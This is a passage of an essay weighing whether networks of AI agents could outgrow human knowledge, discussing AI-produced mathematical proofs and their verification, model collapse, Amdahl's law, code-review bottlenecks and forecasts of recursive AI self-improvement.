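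In August OpenAI published ten more results from an early version of its model Astra. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. People and the model then wrote the papers together, and the model translated each argument into Lean. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried without success. A model that solves ten problems out of ten is far more capable than one that solves ten out of 10,000, though the ten theorems are true in either case.

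It is also unclear how much of the reasoning was new. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports a complaint from a mathematician, Miller, that the proof about packing spheres relies on an argument from his 2016 paper and presents it as new. If he is right, the result is partly a recombination in Weitzman's sense. Human mathematicians also combine old arguments, but they are expected to cite their sources. A reader who doesn't know the source will overestimate what the machine added.

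### Ten thousand agents and one

OpenAI's best-known result also looks the most like the work of a network. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, or about 270 each. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean.

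People had been close to an answer. OpenAI said it began work after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. The two had an AI-assisted proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. *K2-Horizon* (2026) notes that the proof came with a Lean version. They alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI denied this. If the allegation were true, some of the credit would belong to knowledge that the network got from people. Even if it were false, a rumour that a related problem has been solved is useful information about where to look.

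The number of messages doesn't show that the messages helped. To find out, someone would have to run the same 10,000 agents without letting them exchange messages, and compare the results. With that many attempts, a few agents might have found the proof alone.

OpenAI's next release suggests that a single agent can do a lot. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all of them each came from a single agent answering a single prompt. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. These agents relied on published mathematics that the model had learned in training and on their own search, but not on conversation with other agents. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems and published one group of results for roughly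 every 11.

It is still uncertain how many of the results are right. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a sign error in one manuscript, which also invalidated a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three, and Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that it revised 14 more. In the painkiller example, the pharmacist's mistake spread to the nurse in the same way. A system can make progress quickly when its manuscripts build on each other, but each manuscript also inherits the errors of those it builds on.

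*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's repository, about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean versions in October. Infobae gave the same figure on 29 November, so either the translation has slowed or nobody has updated the number. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the remaining results to be right or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. *What the Machine Invented*, which examines 38 of the groups in more detail, labels half of them as formalised, but it bases these labels on claims in the files, not on a full check.

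Experience with other manuscripts supports Sutherland's guess. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking program called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on major problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after correction. In another case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a proof after OSVerify had found a major error in it. Three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found nothing wrong with the repaired version, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated it. The repair and the reviews were all done by OpenAI's models, which probably miss many of the same errors.

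### What a Lean check guarantees

Once Lean accepts a proof, readers don't have to follow every step, but they still have to make sure Lean checked the right statement. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly writes a formal version in which 1 counts as a prime. Lean might then accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. For OpenAI's ten August results, a reader would have to compare twelve formal statements with what the papers claim, which is much less work than reading 249 pages.

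People and models both make mistakes in this translation. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how mathematicians translated 50 published theorems into Lean and reviewed the results by hand. Models then audited the translations and found mistakes in 11 of them. In another seven papers, the models found that the original theorem was false as written because it omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one. A larger collection of 3,604 formal statements had received 511 corrections by October 2026.

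The same problem has come up with Navier–Stokes. *Studying proof data with proof theory* mentions a preprint that identifies places where OpenAI's written proof and its Lean version don't match. The preprint doesn't claim that the written proof is wrong. But if the two versions differ in substance, Lean's verification of its version is no evidence that the written proof is correct.

Even a correct proof may add little to what people understand. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the Navier–Stokes proof is technically correct but have found it very hard to learn anything from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that "the paper is not written for humans". People wanted the proof partly because its methods might help them study turbulence and flight. They now know that a smooth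 flow can break down, but they can't yet use the ideas in the proof.

For at least a few weeks, people failed to absorb what machines had found, even though anybody could download it. The machines may be no better off than the mathematicians. The agents that wrote the proof have finished running, and unless OpenAI trains a model on their work, later models will have to read the 166 pages too.

Mathematics is a special case, because these theorems, like Fermat's, were already part of people's pooled knowledge. Search and reasoning were enough to prove them, with Lean to catch some of the mistakes. In most other subjects, new knowledge has to come from observation.

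### An enzyme and two research papers

In September 2026 Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that a research group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. The two accounts are compatible if Claude added a step to what the group had told it. But the group's four years of laboratory work would then account for much of the discovery, and Claude would have learned from people by reading their findings.

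Such cases are hard to judge because scientists talk to models while they work. A researcher who describes her unpublished results and asks what they might mean has done most of the observing. If the model suggests the right answer, it may have drawn on the whole literature, on her description or on both. One would have to know what she typed to tell how much the model contributed.

Kirgis and colleagues ran a cleaner test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers on machine learning, without the answers, and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both results. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol ended much the same way.

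This is early evidence from only two papers, and authors may judge a rival harshly for answering their own question differently. But the contrast with mathematics makes sense. Lean can check whether a step follows, and a test suite can check whether code runs, but neither can check whether an experiment measures what it is supposed to or whether the question was worth asking. The agents did well at the engineering, where they had automatic feedback, and failed at the part that depended on judgement.

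### When machines learn from machines

A network that learns from its own writing can also lose knowledge. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated this for several generations. The ninth-generation model answered a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

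When models are trained on text written by earlier models, rare facts disappear first. Suppose one page in 1,000 mentions that the valve on the old pump sticks in winter, and a model writes 1,000 new pages, each with the same chance of mentioning it. The chance that none of them does is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 per cent. In that case, the next model never learns about the valve, and neither do its successors. A fact on one page in ten is almost certain to survive. Copying text this way therefore does the most damage to obscure knowledge, which models are already worst at.

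Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't normally throw away the original data. When they kept the human text and added each generation's output to it, their language models did not collapse, and neither did models of images and molecules. They also worked out a simple case exactly, in which a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Call the first model's error E. If each generation's data replaces the last, errors add up, and after n generations the total is nE. If the data accumulates, the second generation's data is only half of the total, so its noise adds only a quarter of E. The third adds a ninth, and so on:

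E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 1.64E

After ten generations, replacing the data gives an error of 10E, while accumulating it gives 1.55E. With accumulation, the error never exceeds 1.64E, however many generations follow.

So keeping the original text can prevent collapse, and Shumailov's group had found that keeping a tenth of it greatly reduced the damage. But old text contains nothing about what has happened since it was written. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found in 2024 that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions in public, fell by about 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites where ChatGPT was less available or less useful. When people ask a chatbot instead, their questions don't produce public answers that the next model can learn from.

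AlphaZero trained almost entirely on its own games and kept getting better. Its training differed from the training behind Shumailov's result because the rules of chess decided the outcome of every game. A model's own text gives it no new information about the world, but a reliable verdict on that text adds some. A network can therefore learn something from proofs that Lean has accepted, or from packing attempts that people have marked as successes, that it couldn't learn from its own unchecked essays.

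Checking for errors doesn't keep knowledge varied, though. Models tend to give similar answers, and people who rely on them may come to look in the same places. Andrew Peterson modelled this in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2025). In his simulation, people can learn either from the full range of sources or more cheaply from an AI that mostly reports the common view. When the AI was 20 per cent cheaper, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times as far from the truth as they did without the discount. The size of the effect depends on his assumptions, and it shrinks if people notice that unusual sources are valuable and seek them out.

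Science itself shows some evidence of narrowing. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues analysed 41 million papers in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2026). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but the AI-assisted papers covered a range of topics almost 5 per cent narrower. The researchers think AI draws people to questions that already have plenty of data. Scientists with plenty of data may also be more likely to use AI, and most of the papers are older than chatbots, so the study can't show how much today's models narrow research.

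A network could assign copies to neglected topics. But if a topic is neglected because there is little data on it, the copies would have little to read, and most of what they wrote would be guesswork until someone took new measurements.

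## If communication were free, what would still slow the growth of knowledge?

A network that shares everything instantly still has to wait for new measurements. How much that matters depends on how much of research is communication in the first place. Suppose communication takes up a share c of the time that a piece of research needs. Everything else takes 1 − c, so if communication became instant and free, research would go

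1 / (1 − c)

times as fast. If c is 30 per cent, research speeds up 1.43 times, and if c is 90 per cent, it speeds up ten times.

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument in 1967 about programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. It explains why enormous bandwidth can make little difference. If communication takes 30 per cent of research time and becomes ten times as fast, research speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.7 + 0.03) = 1.37. If communication becomes a billion times as fast, the factor rises only to 1.43.

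Surveys give a rough idea of c. In 2012, US scientists and social scientists told Carol Tenopir and colleagues that they read an average of 22 scholarly articles a month, at a little over half an hour each. That is about 12 hours, or 7 per cent of a full-time month, so eliminating reading time would speed research up only 1.08 times. Meetings, email and writing papers also take time. In another 2012 survey, by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, leaders of federally funded projects said that administration, such as proposals and progress reports, took 42 per cent of their research time. Much of that is communication of a kind, but a faster channel wouldn't get rid of it.

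The share is larger if it includes education. A researcher who learns for 25 years and then works for 40 spends 38 per cent of that time learning. Skipping those years of learning, as copies of a model do, would give the researcher 1.6 times as many working years.

The formula also assumes that free communication leaves the other work unchanged, which is probably too pessimistic. Researchers sometimes repeat an experiment because they don't know someone has already done it. If a fifth of the other 70 per cent were such repetition, eliminating it would cut that work to 56 per cent and raise the speed-up to 1.79. Even then, a speed-up near ten would be hard to reach.

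### Waiting for results

In January 2020, Moderna and US government scientists settled the design of a Covid vaccine two days after Chinese researchers published the virus's genome. US regulators authorised the vaccine in December, 11 months later. The main trial had 30,000 volunteers, and the researchers had to wait until enough of them had caught Covid to compare those who got the vaccine with those who didn't. More volunteers would have shortened the wait, but nobody could find out in 2020 whether the protection lasted two years.

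That was exceptionally fast. The industry group BIO estimated in 2021 that a new drug takes 10.5 years on average to get from its first trial in people to approval. Part of that time is spent waiting for money, volunteers and regulators, and better organisation could shorten the wait.

A network helps most with experiments that can run side by side. Ten laboratories can test ten doses at once and share the results that evening. The network helps much less when each experiment depends on the last. The patients in the Raynaud's trial took fish oil for six weeks, so ten such trials in sequence, each designed from the previous one's results, would take more than a year however many agents discussed them. Simulations can replace some experiments, but only where people already know the rules well enough to program them.

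### Computing power

AI research has an advantage here because its experiments run on computers, but they use a lot of computing power. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other runs whose weights never went into a product.

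If a company had a hundred times as many AI researchers and the same number of chips, each researcher would have a hundredth as much computing power to test its ideas. Better thinking might make up for fewer experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how far it could by using changes in prices, but their findings were inconclusive.

Better algorithms may also need more computing before they are any use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which a model's capability is

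min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. With both at 10, capability is 100. Doubling A alone leaves it at 100, while doubling both raises it to 400. Real algorithms are not this rigid, but past improvements do seem to have helped large models more than small ones. That could be because researchers who expected to get more chips every year had no reason to look for ideas that work without them.

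Running more chips requires buildings, electricity and the consent of people who live nearby. In the United States, local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Code written faster than people can review it

Software companies have already seen what happens when one step of their work gets much faster. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, batches of code that a colleague normally reviews before they go into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit engineers' spending on AI coding tools.

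The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute only part of this increase to AI. Their main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that AI led developers to submit 1.46 times as many pull requests. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing code grew by a factor of only 1.5. At their old pace, the reviewers could have handled about half of the pull requests.

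| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Written comments by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |

So the bottleneck moved from writing to reviewing, and the company dealt with that mainly by letting machines review. People still approved about half of all pull requests without comment. Pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 20 per cent longer to reach the product after their first human review than others of the same size by the same author.

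Code quality showed no sign of a sudden drop, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and doesn't show how hard the code will be to maintain. A model reviewing code may also miss mistakes made by the model that wrote it, since models tend to make similar errors.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of code to review than those who didn't. This may be because teams with the longest queues are the most likely to try it. The paper also describes a debate between people who see human review as the obstacle to faster software development and people who want someone accountable at every step.

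If a system knows something only when it is reliably right, then its unchecked output isn't yet knowledge, and checking is part of producing knowledge. Where a program can do the checking, as with formal proofs, the wait may be short, but in most of science, checking a claim means doing another experiment. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, warn that people's critical review of agents could become obsolete. Claims would then no longer wait for human review, but they would still need to be checked.

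### Ideas that get harder to find

Research also slows down because people tend to make the easier discoveries first. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this by splitting growth into two parts:

growth rate = number of researchers × productivity of each researcher

Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that rate now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues calculated that research effort across the US economy has to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. According to the blog Nintil, a later study used the same method and found a similar decline in research productivity outside the United States.

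Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether constant percentage growth should be the standard. A doubling today adds far more transistors than a doubling did in 1971. Over 43 years, doubling every two years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. Measured by transistors added, 18 times as many researchers therefore achieve about three million times as much, or about 165,000 times as much each.

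Both calculations are right, and nobody has a unit of knowledge that would show which one to use for science as a whole. But anyone who expects a network's knowledge to keep growing by a steady percentage has to account for Bloom's calculation.

On that version, faster research helps only for a while. Making research ten times as productive has the same effect as 3.3 doublings of effort, or as much as the United States would otherwise need to add over 43 years. After that, effort has to start doubling again, and it may have to double more often than every 13 years, because the difficulty depends on how much people have already found, and a faster network would use up the easy ideas sooner.

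### Decades of progress in a few years?

People who agree that these limits exist still disagree about how much they will hold machines back. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, finds it equally implausible that superhuman AI would transform the world within days and that a shortage of data or the slowness of society would leave it with little to add. He asks what extra intelligence is worth when laboratories, data and people's cooperation stay the same, and expects the answer to vary by field.

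*Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes his prediction that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. By the formula above, this tenfold speed-up would require that waiting AI can't shorten make up at most a tenth of the time such progress takes now.

Amodei argues that much of the delay comes from not knowing enough. Trials are slow partly because most drugs work only slightly better than the alternative. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. This is a good point, but speeding up drug development tenfold would mean getting from the first trial to approval in about a year. The Covid vaccines did this, but governments paid for them and the epidemic provided enough cases to test them. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia would have to wait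 for its patients to age. Amodei's prediction also applies only once much more powerful AI exists, so present evidence can't refute it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much slower change. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, and should lie there, so these limits would remain even if AI learned to improve itself. They distinguish three stages, which Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, explains with examples from law. Invention is making a new language model, innovation is building a legal research tool on it, and diffusion is getting law firms to use the tool.

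Each stage can go only so fast. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to reorganise them. Narayanan notes in a set of slides that 40 per cent of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Use has surely grown in the few years since, but Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

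Slow diffusion limits how much people benefit from knowledge, which is different from limiting knowledge itself. For example, a cure that no hospital uses is still known. But Narayanan thinks slow adoption also slows learning, because AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. This is a serious problem for the argument from sharing, because a thousand agents can learn at a thousand workplaces only if a thousand employers let them in.

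The AI researcher François Chollet went further in 2017 and called an explosion of machine intelligence impossible. *Link (+ scattered notes): Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, a blogger's notes on his essay, covers two of his arguments. The first is that people today can do more than their prehistoric ancestors mainly because of what their civilisation has built up, not because their brains are better. The second is that a growing system runs into friction, because the connections between its parts multiply faster than the parts do. Mind Matters (2018) reports that he expects science to keep advancing at a linear pace.

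The first argument works well against a single machine that makes itself brilliant in isolation, but less well against a network, which could build up knowledge as a civilisation does. The friction is partly the difficulty of communicating, which this section assumes away. That leaves the linear pace, which depends on whether ideas keep getting harder to find.

MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, pointed out that programs had recently become very good at Go very quickly without rewriting themselves. Their progress shows how fast machines can improve when, like AlphaZero, they never have to wait for a trial.

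Cunningham and colleagues put numbers on one part of the dispute, the effect of AI on AI research. They ask what happens when AI algorithms get 1 per cent better while the number of people and chips stays the same. If the rate of further improvement rises by less than 1 per cent, growth gradually fizzles out. If it rises by exactly 1 per cent, growth stays exponential, and if it rises by more, growth accelerates without outside help. They find that it accelerates if the product of three numbers is above one:

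return on research effort × research effort gained per point of capability × points gained from better algorithms

The efficiency of algorithms and the effort put into research have both roughly tripled each year, so the first number is about 1. The third number is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. It is 6.5, the number of points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The second number must therefore be above 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point must raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

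The estimate starts in February 2025, when AI tools gave programmers no clear speed-up. Models have gained about 16 points since then, and Anthropic's staff now report being about four times as productive. The productivity gain is therefore ln 4 / 16, or about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold.

The gap between 9 and 15 per cent is uncertain. If the fourfold gain was real and all came in the last nine points, the estimate would rise from 9 per cent to ln 4 / 9 = 0.154, right at the threshold. If the staff overestimated the gain, as Cunningham and colleagues think likely, and it was really twofold, the estimate would fall to about 4 per cent. They also think the return is rising, so they don't rule out acceleration in the near future.

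Any speedup from AI might not reach every subject, since AI may speed up work that a computer can check quickly, such as improving algorithms or proving theorems, much more than other work. Improving only one of two necessary steps also limits progress. By Amdahl's law, if a training process has two steps that each use half of the computing, eliminating the computing for the first only doubles the overall efficiency.

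These writers mostly disagree about how far better ideas can reduce the waiting. Amodei thinks they can remove most of it in biology, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to determine how fast progress happens. One test would be to measure whether drugs designed with AI get through trials much faster than other drugs, though this would also take years.

### What "eventually" requires

None of these limits necessarily prevents a network from eventually overtaking humanity. A stock of knowledge that grows by a larger percentage each year will overtake one that grows by a smaller percentage if both rates hold, but this could take decades or centuries. Suppose humanity has 1,000 units of knowledge and a network has 100. If humanity's stock grows by 2 per cent a year and the network's by 10 per cent, the network catches up after about 30 years. If the network's stock grows by 3 per cent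 instead, it takes about 236 years.

But growth may not stay exponential. Suppose each batch of discoveries takes twice as much work as the one before. Two groups start from nothing, and one does ten times as much work a year as the other. After 100 years, the faster group has completed about 10 batches and the slower one 6.7. After 1,000 years, they have completed 13.3 and 10. The faster group stays ahead, but its lead never grows beyond about 3.3 batches.

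According to Princeton CITP, the blog of a technology policy centre, the intelligence of machines that design better machines might grow barely faster than linearly. This would happen if their rate of improvement depended only on the logarithm of their intelligence, as seems roughly true of chess programs and computing power. A machine with ten times the intelligence would then improve only slightly faster.

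The lead can also disappear if both sides approach the same limit on what can be known. Suppose there are only 5,000 units to know, and each year humanity learns 2 per cent of what it doesn't yet know while the network learns 10 per cent. The network passes humanity in the third year and is about 2,080 units ahead after 22 years. But its lead falls to 530 after 100 years and 70 after 200, because the network has almost nothing left to learn and humanity is catching up.

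A limit that high might not matter to anyone alive today. In a discussion of the paper *Don't Fear the Reaper*, one commenter objects that a limit on self-improvement is irrelevant if it is far above human level. Another notes that mould in a fridge and a nuclear explosion both look exponential at first and then level off, at very different sizes. Which comparison fits self-improvement better depends on where the limit is.

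A shared bottleneck matters more than a shared ceiling. If people and machines depend on the same hundred clinical trials a year, they both get the same hundred results. The network may read them sooner and learn more from them, but the trials themselves give it no lead.

The network also gains on humanity more slowly if people learn what machines find. In the first section's example, the network started 900 units behind, added 40 a year to humanity's 10, and caught up in 30 years. Suppose people absorb 30 of the network's 40 new units each year. Humanity then also adds 40 a year, and the gap stays at 900. If the network learns humanity's 10 new units as well, it adds 50 a year and takes 90 years to catch up.

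People can read only so much, though. If they can absorb at most 30 units a year and the network's own output rises to 400, humanity still adds 40 a year while the network adds 410. The gap of 900 closes in less than two and a half years. The company that doubled its pull requests ran into this limit with code, even though its reviewers were specialists in what they were reading.
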